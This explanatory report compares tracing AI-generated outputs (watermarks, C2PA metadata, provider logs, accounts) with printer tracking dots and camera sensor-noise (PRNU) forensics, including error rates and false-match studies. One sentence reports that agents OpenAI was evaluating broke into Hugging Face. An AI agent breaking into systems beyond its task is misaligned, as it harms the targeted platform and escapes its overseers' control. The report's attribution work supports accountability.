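# Tracing harmful AI outputs to their source: reliability and privacy, judged against printer tracking dots and camera forensics

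## What must an investigator establish to trace an output?

Source attribution means establishing which model, device, provider or account produced a given output. An AI system's output may be an image, a text, a voice recording, or an action that an AI agent (a program that uses a model to plan and carry out actions) took on someone else's server. Police, platforms' abuse teams, journalists and AI companies have reasons to trace these outputs.

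Investigators have had similar tools for paper and photographs for years. Many colour laser printers mark every page with tiny yellow tracking dots that encode the printer's serial number and often the date and time. The pixels in a camera sensor differ slightly in their sensitivity to light, and these fixed differences, called photo response non-uniformity (PRNU), leave a faint pattern in every photograph.

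Clark and Landau, in an essay on attribution on the Internet, describe attribution as several problems, since the owner of a machine, its location and the individual responsible for an act are different answers. Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016), separates the machine, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible, and argues that which one to look for depends on what the decision-maker intends to do with the answer. For a suspected AI output, an investigator must first establish whether an AI system made it, which model and version was used, and who was running that model.

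### From the file to the person

In an invented case, an anonymous account posts a photograph six days before a local election. It shows a town councillor accepting an envelope of cash from a property developer in a car park. The councillor says the meeting never happened. The investigator has only the image file.

**Did an AI system make it?** The investigator can start with the SynthID Detector, a website that Google opened to the public in October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). SynthID is a watermark, a hidden signal that a company deliberately adds to an output so that a matching detector can find it later. The site checks for marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and returns either "detected" or "not detected" (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). It will later check for Apple's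 marks too (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*).

If the answer is "detected", the file has almost certainly passed through an AI model, but the scene may still be partly real. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for the Gemini assistant, says a hit there means that Google's AI created or edited all or part of the image. A real photograph of the two men in the car park, with the envelope added by AI, would give the same result as a complete fabrication. The investigator would have learned even less from "not detected", because the image might come from a company that does not use SynthID, or heavy editing might have degraded the mark.

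**Which model, and which version?** Naming an image's generator takes different evidence from detecting that the image is synthetic. Detectors rely on features that generated images share (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026, *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*), while attribution relies on traces specific to one generator. Finding a watermark may not help identify the generator.

OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the documentation for the company's checking tool, describes two checks that can give different results for the same file. One reads provenance metadata, which is signed information about a file's origin, attached to the file in a format set by the C2PA standard. This check can return the issuer, the model and the time of generation. The other looks for a SynthID watermark, but may leave the model and time fields empty even when it finds one. In the documentation's sample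 response for one image, the metadata check returns OpenAI as the issuer, "gpt-image" as the model and a time exact to the second, while the watermark check finds nothing.

Suppose the poster uploaded the original file of the councillor's image to a site that kept the metadata. The investigator then has a company, a time and the name of a model, though perhaps not its version.

**Who was running the model?** The company that serves a customer may not have built the model, since an app can carry its own brand and send every request to another company's model. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, therefore separately records the "provider", which puts a system on the market under its own name, and the "upstream provider", which supplied the component through which the harm occurred.

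There may also be no provider. If a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that make up the model), anyone with a good enough computer can run it privately. The investigator may then identify the model correctly but have no company to ask about its user. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace AI agents to accounts, but excludes privately run models because no vendor sees the calls.

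An investigator must establish which account was used to generate the output. OpenAI warns users of its checking tool not to "infer a prompt, account, or individual creator" from a result. The account appears in the provider log, the record an AI company keeps of accounts, prompts, outputs and network activity. Chocron and colleagues assume a log that records the input, output, timestamp, session identifier and account for every call to the model.

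The difficulty is finding the right log entry. The victim sees the harm but the vendor holds the log, so neither can connect the two alone. When agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without learning whose agents they were. The source was identified only when its investigation was connected with a separate one at OpenAI. In the councillor's case, the metadata links the picture to the log, so the investigator can ask one company, through whatever legal process applies, to look for that picture in a few seconds of its log. Without the metadata, the investigator would have to guess which companies to approach.

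An investigator must establish who generated the output. An account has a registered name, a network address and perhaps a payment card, but the address may not lead to the person responsible. In Lin's example, someone attacks a Defense Department computer in San Francisco, and the traffic comes from an address in Arkansas. Investigators find the Internet provider that holds the address and subpoena the subscriber's name. The provider may be unable to identify the subscriber, because it may have deleted its records of who had which address or may share one address among many customers. If it does identify the subscriber, investigators find an 84-year-old woman whose computer a man in Greece has taken over.

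The account used to make the councillor's image could likewise belong to a campaign office where four people know the password. Someone else may have asked for the picture and paid for it. Whoever posted it may have had no part in making it. *Whose Risks Count?* treats whoever makes an output as the system's user, but not a page that only publishes it.

Forensic scientists sort claims like these into levels. In the University of Dundee's *Hierarchy of propositions*, the levels include source (the glass on a defendant's clothes came from the smashed window), activity (the defendant fired the gun) and offence (the defendant committed murder). The university's companion page, *Source level propositions*, points out that claims about source leave open how and why a trace got where it was. *The potential of digital traces in providing evidence at activity level* (de Poot, 2020) adds that such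 claims are often not enough to tie a suspect to a crime. Everything the investigator has learned about the councillor's image, from the watermark to the account, concerns source. The claim that a particular person typed the prompt is about activity and needs separate evidence.

### Traces, marks and records

The evidence comes in three kinds: intrinsic traces, added marks and records. An intrinsic trace is a pattern that a device or model leaves in its output without anyone intending it. PRNU is the classic example, and Livne and colleagues describe the residues of image generators as its counterpart. Added marks are deliberate and include tracking dots, watermarks and provenance metadata. According to OpenAI, metadata can hold more detail, while a watermark is part of the image or sound itself and may outlast edits that remove metadata. Some watermarks also carry a payload, which is information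 such as a provider's name or an account number. Records are kept apart from the output, and the important one for AI is the provider log.

Printer researchers were already distinguishing traces from deliberate marks in 2004. A team at Purdue University found that small variations in a printer's drum speed leave bands of light and dark on the page, an "intrinsic signature" specific to each machine, Purdue News reported. Changing the cartridge broke the link between the printer and its earlier pages, so the team also wrote software that made the printer embed an "extrinsic signature", which did not depend on the cartridge. *Information hiding in printed documents* calls the first strategy passive and the second active.

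AI investigators face much the same choice. An intrinsic trace requires nobody's cooperation. Watermarks depend on the model's developers, as *IncreFA* (2026) notes, and most images in circulation have none, according to Livne and colleagues. Records exist only if a company chooses to keep them. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the European Union's 2026 code of practice on marking AI content requires digital signatures on metadata but leaves internal logging optional.

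An investigator usually needs both a mark in the output and records that link the mark to a person. The serial number in a page's dots leads to a person only if somebody recorded who bought or used the printer, and an account number in a watermark is meaningless without the provider's customer files.

### What printers and cameras can teach, and where they differ

Tracking dots and PRNU are fair comparisons for AI tracing because each is a clear example of one kind of trace. Manufacturers add the dots on purpose, whether or not the buyer wants them, while PRNU is sensor noise that nobody designed. With both, as with AI tracing, the investigator must still link the source to a person.

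That last step is much easier for a printer or a camera, because each is a single physical object that a household or an office uses. The anonymity set (the group of people who could have produced an output, given what the mark reveals) might be a family of four or thirty colleagues. For a popular AI model, it is millions of people. Identifying the model behind an image is more like identifying the make of a camera than the individual camera. The closest equivalent of the individual camera is the account, which a model's intrinsic trace cannot identify when every customer's request runs through the same weights.

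Weights can also be copied exactly, so a downloaded model leaves the same trace whichever computer runs it, whereas two camera sensors from the same production line have different flaws. Many owners also fine-tune their copies (train them further on new material), which produces models that closely resemble the original. Livne and colleagues estimate that open sharing platforms hold hundreds of thousands of distinct saved models, with more added daily. Police who seize a camera can take as many test photographs with it as they like, but a provider may have withdrawn or altered a hosted model before anyone tries to compare its outputs.

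### Error rates and the size of the search

Two numbers describe how well a matching test works. The true positive rate is the share of comparisons with the right source that the method reports as a match. The false positive rate is the share of comparisons with a wrong source that it reports as a match. A looser threshold raises both, so neither figure means much without the other. Rijo reports that Google DeepMind's tests of SynthID-O, a variant of its image watermark for outside partners, gave a true positive rate of 99.72% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At those rates, the detector would find 9,972 of 10,000 marked images, even after the harshest distortions in the test, and would wrongly flag 10 of 10,000 unmarked ones.

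The strength of a match as evidence depends on how many candidates the investigator compared. Suppose a test with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 and a true positive rate of 99% is run against a million candidates, one of which is the true source. The 999,999 wrong candidates produce about 100 false matches. The true source will very probably match too, but any one match, taken alone, has only about a 1% chance of being right.

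Now run the same test on six suspects, one of whom is the source. The five wrong candidates yield 0.0005 false matches on average, so the risk of a false match against anybody is about 1 in 2,000. The general rule is:

odds after a match = odds before × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate)

The likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,900. With six suspects, multiplying by this ratio raises the odds that a given suspect is the source from 1 to 5 to 1,980 to 1. With a million candidates, the odds are still about 100 to 1 against.

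The calculation is valid if the investigator chose the six suspects on other grounds, such as who had a motive and who knew the car park. It is not valid if the six came from the hundred-odd matches in the million-candidate search, because then they are suspects only for having passed this test, and running it again adds no evidence.

The calculation also assumes that the true source is among the candidates. Researchers call a method closed-set attribution if it chooses from a known list of sources. Open-set attribution also allows for a source that is not on the list. Livne and colleagues report 98.9% closed-set accuracy in naming which of 25 generators made an image, where blind guessing would score 4%. A classifier that can only choose among those 25 will still name one of them when an image comes from a different generator, and *Face-trace* (2026) warns that its answers then become unreliable.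 Closed-set methods assume that training covered every generator, as *Attribution as Retrieval* (2026) points out, so they become less reliable as new generators are released.

Livne and colleagues trained a classifier on images from 17 generators and tested it on images from ten others. It was worst at rejecting images from fine-tuned variants of the generators it knew, which it confidently attributed to a related model. False matches are therefore more likely between related models, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 measured on unrelated models is a poor guide to how often a test will confuse two fine-tunes of the same one. If all six suspects in the councillor's case had run private copies of the same downloaded model, even a flawless test for that model would match all of them.

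## How do printer tracking dots identify a machine?

Tracking dots are about a tenth of a millimetre wide and about a millimetre apart, according to ScienceBlogs' *News about the yellow dots on laser printouts*. The printer's firmware, its built-in software, adds them to whatever the user prints. The pattern repeats about 150 times on an A4 sheet, so an examiner can read it from a scrap of paper or from a page mostly covered in text. Dot size varies between printers. For *Printer Watermark Obfuscation*, Embar, McHugh and Wesselman measured the output of four printers on their campus. Three printed dots about 0.19 mm across, and the fourth printed tiny dashes.

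Yellow is the hardest of a colour printer's four toners to see on white paper. It absorbs blue light and reflects most other light, so a yellow dot barely stands out from the page in ordinary light. Under a pure blue lamp, the paper stays bright and the dots look black. Software can produce the same contrast by isolating the blue part of a scanned image. *Revealing Traces in printouts and scans* (2022), by dys2p, a group that runs a copy shop in Leipzig, used this method to make the dots visible.

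In all four printers that Embar and colleagues tested, the firmware kept the dot pattern distinguishable in solid yellow areas, which would otherwise hide yellow dots. The Konica Minolta left a white gap where each dot would have been. The HP machines printed the dot and left white space above and below it.

### Reading a Xerox page

The best-documented pattern comes from Xerox's DocuColor printers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, decoded it in 2005. EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* describes a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows, where a dot stands for 1 and a blank for 0. The top row and leftmost column are used to catch reading errors. In each of the other columns, the dots below the top row are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 from top to bottom, and the column's value is the sum of the dots present.

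Take an invented page from a printer with the serial number 00654321, the number EFF uses as its example. Counting columns from the left, an examiner would find these values:

| Column | Meaning | Rows that have a dot | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | minute | 16, 8, 2 | 26 |
| 5 | hour | 8, 1 | 9 |
| 6 | day | 8, 4, 2 | 14 |
| 7 | month | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 8 | year | 4, 1 | 5 |
| 11 | serial number, digits 7 and 8 | 16, 4, 1 | 21 |
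| 12 | serial number, digits 5 and 6 | 32, 8, 2, 1 | 43 |
| 13 | serial number, digits 3 and 4 | 64, 1 | 65 |
| 14 | serial number, digits 1 and 2 | none | 00 |

The printer made this page at 9:26 on 14 March 2005, according to its clock, which may be wrong or set to another time zone. Columns 3, 4 and 9 are unused, and column 10 is normally full of dots and acts as a separator. Column 15 stays the same on every page from a given printer, but EFF did not establish what it means.

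The error check uses parity, meaning whether the number of dots is odd or even. The printer adds dots to the top row and left column so that every column, and every row except the top one, has an odd number of dots. In the example, the hour column has two dots, worth 8 and 1, so the printer adds a third at the top.

Suppose the examiner misses the dot worth 8 and reads the hour as 1. Column 5 then appears to have two dots, an even number, and the row worth 8 also appears even, with four dots instead of five. The mistake must be where that column and row cross. The decoding program that EFF (2005) released corrects such an error automatically. If more than one row or more than one column fails the check, the program warns that it cannot correct the errors but still decodes the faulty grid.

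One correctable error in 120 positions is not much protection. Beekhof, Voloshynovskiy and colleagues, in *Document Forensics based on Steganographic Anti-Counterfeiting Markings and Mobile Architectures*, calculated how often decoding would fail. If the examiner misjudges each position with probability *p*, a single copy of the pattern is unreadable with probability:

1 − (1 − *p*)^120 − 120*p*(1 − *p*)^119

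If an examiner misjudges one position in twenty, reading a single copy of the code fails 98% of the time. If the examiner compares eleven copies and takes a majority vote at each position, the same error rate causes a failure less than once in a million attempts. On a page that holds 150 copies, eleven take up about a fourteenth of the space. Beekhof and colleagues conclude that fewer than five copies are unreliable at almost any error rate, and that using more than 30 adds little.

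The calculation assumes that mistakes in different copies are independent, but they may not be. A nearly empty yellow cartridge, which dys2p warns can spoil an analysis, would weaken every copy on the page.

### How EFF broke the code

Xerox had indicated that only the US Secret Service could read the dots, according to EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*. EFF had no documentation to work from, so in *Is Your Printer Spying On You?* (2005) it asked the public to print a set of test sheets on any colour laser printer they could reach and send them in.

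The team received several hundred sets from about 100 printer models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots*. At first the team examined every sheet by eye. Two volunteers, Patrick Murphy and Joel Alwen, then began typing the patterns into text files, which made them much easier to compare. Another member, the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang, modified a scanner to shine extra blue light on the pages.

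Seth Schoen, EFF's staff technologist, had expected to find only a serial number and a model number. But when the team printed the same page repeatedly on one printer, the right-hand side of the grid stayed the same while other parts changed in small steps. This suggested that the changing parts recorded the time, since a printer's identity stays the same from page to page. Huang ran a similar experiment, printing pages about a minute apart on two DocuColor 12 machines. The copier displays its serial number in a menu, so Huang could sort the scans on bunniestudios by machine.

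Breaking the code took about a week once the printouts had arrived, and Schoen put the cost of the whole project at under $1,000. It was cheap because Xerox had hidden the numbers but not encrypted them, so anyone who could see the dots and had enough pages of known origin could have worked out the code.

### Other manufacturers' patterns

EFF decoded only the DocuColor line. The broadest later survey came from the Technical University of Dresden, whose *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018) describes a collection of 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers. DFKI, a German AI research centre, supplied part of the collection. Sophos News (2018) reports that the researchers found four pattern formats, at least one of them previously unknown.

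In *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents*, Richter, Escher and colleagues (2018) turned to tracking dots because methods based on the quirks of the printing process usually identify only the printer's model, while a deliberate code can identify a single device. Their software, deda, finds and decodes known dot patterns, and can also mask them.

The deda software does not recognise every dot pattern. The Canon copier in dys2p's shop prints 18 dots in what seems to be a 16 by 32 grid. dys2p could see the dots plainly in an image editor, but deda's main program reported that the page had none. Stephan Escher of the Dresden team told dys2p that the team had too few Canon samples to analyse, and that Canon's patterns are harder to detect than other manufacturers'.

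The Canon pattern also stays the same whatever the date, time or content of the page. dys2p thinks it probably encodes the copier's serial number, JWF11162, but cannot show how. ScienceBlogs presented the pattern to its readers as an unsolved puzzle, along with five more serial numbers from the same model.

An examiner can still use a pattern that nobody has deciphered. If police have a suspect's printer, they can print a test page and see whether the dots match. Without a suspect, the spacing of the pattern can narrow the search to a group of models. *Automatic Counterfeit Protection System Code Classification* (van Beusekom, Schreyer and Breuel) describes software that measures this spacing, tested on 67 of the pages EFF had collected. The software got the vertical distance between repeats right on 61 pages (91%), and both the vertical and horizontal distances right on 57 (85%). It failed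 where a worn drum had scattered toner over the page, where the repeats were slightly out of line, and where a printer put dots only near the printed areas. These figures measure how well software recognises a type of pattern, not how often an examiner would read a serial number correctly.

### From serial number to person

According to van Beusekom and colleagues, the official procedure is for a licensed laboratory to extract a code from the page and send it to the manufacturer, which then looks up the printer's owner in its database.

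That works only if the manufacturer knows who has the printer. ULD's *Vorsicht* (2019), a report by the data protection authority of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, quotes a claim that Canon knows from service contracts and product registrations where its machines are. An office copier is likely to have a service contract, but a cheap printer bought second-hand and never registered may have left no record of its present owner.

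If the owner is an organisation, the next step is to check the printer's log. When ULD examined the multifunction printer in its own offices, it found that such machines keep logs by default and that anyone could view them. The entries pointed to individual computers and, depending on the settings, to user accounts. The time in a DocuColor code is almost as useful as the serial number, because the investigator can use it to find the right minute in the log. With the dots from dys2p's Canon, the investigator would have to consider every colour page the machine had ever produced.

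The dots on a customer's page lead to a copy shop in Leipzig and no further. A search of the shop might find nothing, because dys2p has set the copier to overwrite its data during each job, resets it about once a month, and has no cameras. The DocuColor raised the same difficulty. Tom's Hardware describes it as an expensive, high-volume machine found in print shops such as Kinko's, and one of the site's reporters tried it out by walking into a branch and using a free machine.

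We therefore can't infer the accuracy of an accusation from the accuracy of a reading. Even without any records, though, an examiner can use readings to connect documents. Two pages with the same serial number came from the same machine, and if the code includes the time, the examiner can tell which was printed first.

### Newer printers and other marks

Nobody outside the industry has a complete list of which printers add dots. EFF's *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots* covers well over a hundred models, but a "no" means only that EFF saw no yellow dots. For example, EFF saw none from HP's Color LaserJet 8500 series but still suspected some other mark, because most Color LaserJets had dots. The list also lacked the four printers that Embar and colleagues tested when they checked it, and all four printed dots.

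EFF has since stopped updating the list. In 2017 it added a warning that all recent colour laser printers probably print some kind of tracking code, "not necessarily using yellow dots". EFF names no printer that uses a different code, and says it does not know how to tell whether a given machine does. When the Dresden researchers asked manufacturers about the technology, most declined to comment.

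dys2p examined 200 documents from 200 companies, associations and public bodies, most of them dated between 2020 and 2023, and found tracking dots on 32. Of those 32, 29 were among the 47 documents that dys2p classed as colour prints. Another 17 colour prints had no dots, and one was unclear. Some of the 17 may have come from inkjet printers, which as far as EFF knows do not encode their serial numbers, so the sample cannot show how many new laser printers leave dots out.

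Three of the 32 looked like black-and-white pages. dys2p notes that its sample included pre-printed stationery, where the dots could have come from the printer that produced the letterhead. In that case, an examiner who overlooked this would trace the letter to the wrong printer.

Printing in black only seems to prevent yellow dots. Neither dys2p nor ULD found any on pages their machines printed that way. ULD cautions that such a page could still have another kind of mark, as the Purdue team's embedded signature had already suggested. Under a microscope, dys2p also saw small blue specks on most of its paper, including sheets fresh from the packet. It recognised no pattern in them and does not know whether they are a paper manufacturer's code or an accident of production.

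## How reliably does sensor noise identify a camera?

PRNU is the faint pattern that a sensor leaves in its photographs. Unlike printer tracking dots, it does not encode a serial number that anyone who knows the code can read. An examiner can only compare a disputed photograph with others from a known camera and judge whether the patterns agree. The value of a match therefore depends on how often photographs from other cameras agree just as closely.

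### Where the pattern comes from

A camera sensor is a grid of silicon pixels, each a few thousandths of a millimetre across, that turn light into electric charge. *Advanced Steganographic and Digital Forensic Methods* (Fridrich, 2009), a report to the US Air Force, attributes PRNU to slight differences in the light-sensitive area of each pixel and to silicon that is not perfectly uniform. Under the same light, some pixels always collect slightly more charge than their neighbours.

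Fridrich averaged 120 evenly lit grey images from a four-megapixel Canon G2, which cancelled the noise that changes from shot to shot and left the fixed pattern of differences between pixels. Pixels typically deviated by about 0.7 of a brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255, or roughly half a percent at mid-grey. That is too small to notice by eye, but two sensors are very unlikely to match by chance across four million pixels.

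PRNU multiplies the light that reaches a pixel. A pixel that is 1% too sensitive turns a brightness of 200 into 202, but a brightness of 50 into only 50.5. The usual model is:

*I* = *S* × (1 + *K*) + *N*

Here *I* is the brightness recorded at a pixel, *S* is what a perfect sensor would have recorded, *K* is the pixel's fixed error (0.01 in the example), and *N* is all other noise. A photograph contains no PRNU in black areas, because there is no light for *K* to multiply, or in badly overexposed areas, because every pixel there has reached its limit and gives the same reading.

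According to Fridrich, the pattern is stable over the sensor's life and does not depend on the lens or settings. It also survives JPEG compression and many ordinary edits.

### Comparing a photograph with a camera

The examiner first has to estimate *K* for every pixel of the suspect camera. One photograph is not enough, because the scene is much stronger than the noise. The standard method starts with a denoising filter, which removes fine grain but keeps most of the scene. Subtracting the filtered photograph, *F*(*I*), from the original leaves a residual, *W*:

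*W* = *I* − *F*(*I*)

The residual contains the PRNU, some random noise, and bits of the scene that the filter mistook for noise, such as edges and foliage. Only the PRNU stays the same from one photograph to the next, so the examiner combines the residuals of many reference photographs. For each pixel, the estimate is:

*K̂* = (*W*₁*I*₁ + *W*₂*I*₂ + … + *W*ₙ*I*ₙ) ÷ (*I*₁² + *I*₂² + … + *I*ₙ²)

*K̂* is the estimate of *K*, and the subscripts number the reference photographs from 1 to *n*. The formula gives more weight to bright photographs, where PRNU is stronger. Suppose a pixel's true error is 0.01. Its residual is 2.5 in a photograph where its brightness is 200, and 0 in one where its brightness is 50. The formula gives (2.5 × 200 + 0 × 50) ÷ (200² + 50²), or about 0.012. Giving both photographs equal weight would produce 0.006.

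Fridrich reports that 20 to 50 ordinary photographs give a good estimate of a camera's noise pattern, and that about half as many are enough if they show only sky. The best reference pictures are out-of-focus shots of bright cloud.

The estimate also picks up patterns that other cameras of the same model share. For example, most sensor pixels record only red, green or blue, and the camera fills in the missing colours from neighbouring pixels, which leaves a regular trace. Fridrich suppresses such traces by subtracting the average of each row and column from the estimate. This works for patterns that repeat along rows and columns, which were the main shared patterns in cameras at the time.

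The examiner then extracts the residual from the disputed photograph, and multiplies *K̂* by the photograph's brightness to predict the pattern the suspect camera would have left in it. The correlation ρ between the prediction and the residual measures how closely they agree.

Cropping may have moved the pixels, so the software slides one pattern across the other and calculates ρ at every displacement. If the camera is the right one, ρ should have a sharp peak where the pixels line up. The peak-to-correlation energy (PCE) measures how far the peak stands out:

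PCE = ρ(peak)² ÷ average of ρ(*s*)² over the other displacements *s*

The average leaves out a small square around the peak, usually 11 by 11 pixels. At a PCE of 60, the correlation at the peak is about 7.7 times (the square root of 60) its typical size elsewhere. Kirchner (2022) explains in *Sensor Fingerprints* that PCE reduces the need to set a separate threshold for each sensor.

One of Fridrich's experiments tested 720 pictures taken with the Canon G2 over four years. Software cropped each picture by a random amount, shrank it to as little as half size and compressed it. The method matched all but two to the camera, and both of those were full of fine texture. It rejected all 915 photographs from more than 100 other cameras.

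### Why examiners use a threshold of 60

To set the threshold, Fridrich calculated the risk of a false match by assuming that correlations with the wrong camera follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The chance that one of them reaches a given PCE is then:

*p* = *Q*(√PCE)

*Q*(*x*) is the share of the bell curve more than *x* standard deviations above its mean. If the software tries *k* combinations of displacement and scale, the chance of at least one false match is at most 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a wider search needs a higher threshold. For a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 on the Canon G2, Fridrich's thresholds ranged from about 45 for a search that allowed for slight shrinking to about 56 for one that allowed for shrinking to three-tenths of the original size. A threshold of 60 is slightly above that range.

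It became customary because of a much larger test. *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (Goljan, Fridrich and Filler, 2009) used more than a million Flickr photographs from 6,896 cameras of 150 models. At a threshold of 60, according to Kirchner, the true positive rate was 97.62% and the false positive rate was 2.4 in 100,000. A match at those rates multiplies the odds that the suspect camera took the photograph by about 40,000.

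Even so, false matches were far more common than the bell-curve formula predicts. The test produced one in 42,000 comparisons, while the formula gives about one in 20 million for a search over ten million displacements. Most of the false matches therefore probably had some cause other than chance, such as a pattern that two cameras shared or a photograph listed under the wrong camera. This seemed to matter little because false matches were still rare.

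*Identification of Cameras With Photo Response Non-Uniformity (PRNU) in Large Databases* (Geradts and Van Houten, 2010) describes PRNU as "a unique sensor noise pattern" present in all the images and videos a camera produces. Geradts and Van Houten worked at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, which later developed PRNU software for police. Investigators around the world came to use the method, often in cases of child sexual exploitation.

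### False matches on newer phones

In *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness* (2020), Iuliani, Fontani and Piva pointed out that most of the evidence for PRNU came from devices released years earlier. Newer phones process pictures much more heavily, merging several exposures into one, combining neighbouring pixels, and using machine learning to improve the result.

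The team collected just over 33,000 Flickr photographs from 45 phone models and 25 camera models, looking for ten owners of each. It rejected photographs whose metadata named the wrong model or an editing program, and those below the intended resolution. The team built a reference pattern for each device from 20 to 35 photographs. It then compared the pattern with the same owner's other photographs, and with photographs other people took on the same model. The second comparison matters when two suspects own the same kind of phone.

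Many models passed. At the threshold of 60, 12 of the 13 iPhone models had false positive rates below 1%, and the Galaxy S7 and S9 had no false matches at all. Others did very badly:

| Device | Resolution | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei P20 Pro | 10 megapixels | 28.6% |
| Huawei Mate 20 Pro | 20 megapixels | 27.4% |
| Samsung Galaxy S10 | 12 megapixels | 18.1% |
| Samsung Galaxy A50 | 12 megapixels | 10.8% |
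| Apple iPhone 11 Pro | 12 megapixels | 8.5% |
| Fujifilm X-T30 | 26 megapixels | 99.2% |

The P20 Pro figure comes from only two phones, so it may not be typical of the model. The X-T30 result is harder to dismiss because the team could confirm from serial numbers in the metadata that different owners had different cameras.

With a false positive rate of 28.6%, a match multiplies the odds that the camera took the image by at most 3.5, even if the method never misses a true match. In the 2009 test, a match multiplied them by about 40,000. Part of the gap may exist because Iuliani and colleagues compared only devices of the same model. But PRNU was supposed to be better than other traces at telling such devices apart.

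On the affected models, photographs from the wrong device often scored well above the median for photographs from the right one. Raising the threshold enough to exclude those false matches would therefore also reject more than half of the true ones.

The team could not find a single cause for the false matches. The Mate 20 Pro produced them at 10 and 20 megapixels but not at its full 40. This suggested that the cause was pixel binning, in which a phone merges neighbouring pixels to make a smaller picture. But the Huawei P30 Lite also uses binning, and its false positive rate was negligible.

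### Patterns that software adds

Any pattern that a phone's software puts in the same place in every photograph survives the averaging, as PRNU does, so the reference pattern contains both. A photograph from another phone with the same software contains the shared pattern too, so it correlates with the reference pattern even though the sensors differ. If the shared pattern is stronger than the PRNU, the wrong phone can score about as well as the right one. Researchers call these shared patterns non-unique artefacts.

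The iPhone 11 Pro is the best-understood case. All its false matches involved three owners, whose location tags put them far apart, and most of the photographs were in portrait mode. *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Pérez-Miguélez, 2025) describes how this mode works. The phone estimates how far away each part of the scene is and blurs the background behind the subject to imitate a larger camera. This also removes natural grain, so the software adds artificial noise to make the background look realistic.

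The software adjusts the strength of this noise to suit the picture, but always starts from a base pattern fixed for a given iPhone model and version of iOS, Apple's phone software. All the phones the team examined from the iPhone 13 to the iPhone 15 shared the same base pattern.

Once the researchers knew the pattern, they could find the parts of a photograph that contained it and exclude them from both the reference and the comparison. This left few errors in the three owners' photographs at the threshold of 60, and raising the threshold to 160 left only one missed match. The higher threshold helped here because the shared pattern no longer inflated the scores.

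The artificial noise can also help trace a photograph. In a collection of 10,079 photographs, the team's detector found 401 of the 402 that contained Apple's pattern, with no false positives. A match narrows the source to certain iPhone models and iOS versions but cannot identify an individual phone.

Samsung's shared patterns are less well understood. In *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025), Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río report a diagonal pattern in the international versions of the Galaxy S9, S9+, S10 and S10+. It appears in photographs from both the wide and telephoto cameras of an S10, even though these have separate sensors. The American versions of these models do not have it, so an error rate measured on phones bought in one country may not apply in another.

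The team also tested the mid-range Galaxy A53, A54, A55 and A56. Most PCE scores were above 10,000, whether or not the photograph came from the phone being tested. At the usual threshold of 60, PCE could not distinguish between phones of the same model.

Some Samsung phones can avoid this problem by saving raw photographs. On the S10, these skip the processing that adds the diagonal pattern. With a reference pattern built from raw photographs, the team found 94% of the true matches and had no false ones at the threshold of 60. But an examiner needs the phone to take raw photographs, so this method does not work with only a suspect's online pictures. The mid-range models cannot save raw files.

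The S10 test missed 6% of true matches because of a different kind of processing from the one that can cause false matches. A phone can merge several exposures taken in quick succession to handle scenes with both bright and dark areas. It has to shift parts of each exposure to line up the scene, so the sensor pattern no longer lines up with the reference.

Editing software can also cause false matches. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues recount that Butora and Bas traced many false matches between single-lens reflex cameras to a pattern that Adobe's software adds when it converts raw files into ordinary images. The software could therefore make photos from two different cameras appear to come from the same one.

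### Correcting for what similar phones share

Removing each shared pattern separately requires a new investigation for every model and software version. Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, tried a more general correction. They compared each photograph with the suspect phone and also with other phones of the same model running the same software. They then subtracted the average score of the other phones:

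ΔsPCE = sPCE for the suspect phone − average sPCE for the other phones

The "s" in sPCE stands for "signed", because the score is negative when the correlation is negative. The team calculated it only at the position where the pixels should line up, without searching for cropping. If a shared pattern adds about the same amount to every phone's score, the subtraction removes that amount and leaves the part that depends on the individual sensor.

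The study used 30 recent phones and 40 photographs from each, half for reference and half for testing. The team used only photographs with each phone's most common type of processing and excluded digital zoom. The table gives the share of true matches detected with each score when the threshold allowed 5% false matches. It identifies the Samsung versions by the last four characters of their software names.

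| Phone and software | Phones | Usual score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 10 Pro XL | 4 | 52.5% | 77.5% |
| Pixel 10 Pro | 6 | 50.8% | 60.0% |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra, BYLR | 5 | 30.0% | 44.0% |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra, CZF5 | 3 | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra, BZBB | 2 | 47.5% | 70.0% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.2 | 4 | 13.8% | 90.0% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.1 | 4 | 11.2% | 93.8% |
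| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.0.1 | 2 | 32.5% | 77.5% |

The usual score did badly in all eight groups. To keep false matches down to 5%, the team had to set the score's threshold between 213 and 2,652, depending on the group. At the customary threshold of 60, at least 5% of comparisons with the wrong phone would have counted as matches in every group.

The improvement on the iPhones is good evidence that their photographs still contain PRNU, hidden by a stronger shared pattern. The correction helped much less on the Samsung phones and the Pixel 10 Pro. For one group of Galaxy S25 Ultras, the test still missed more than half of the true matches.

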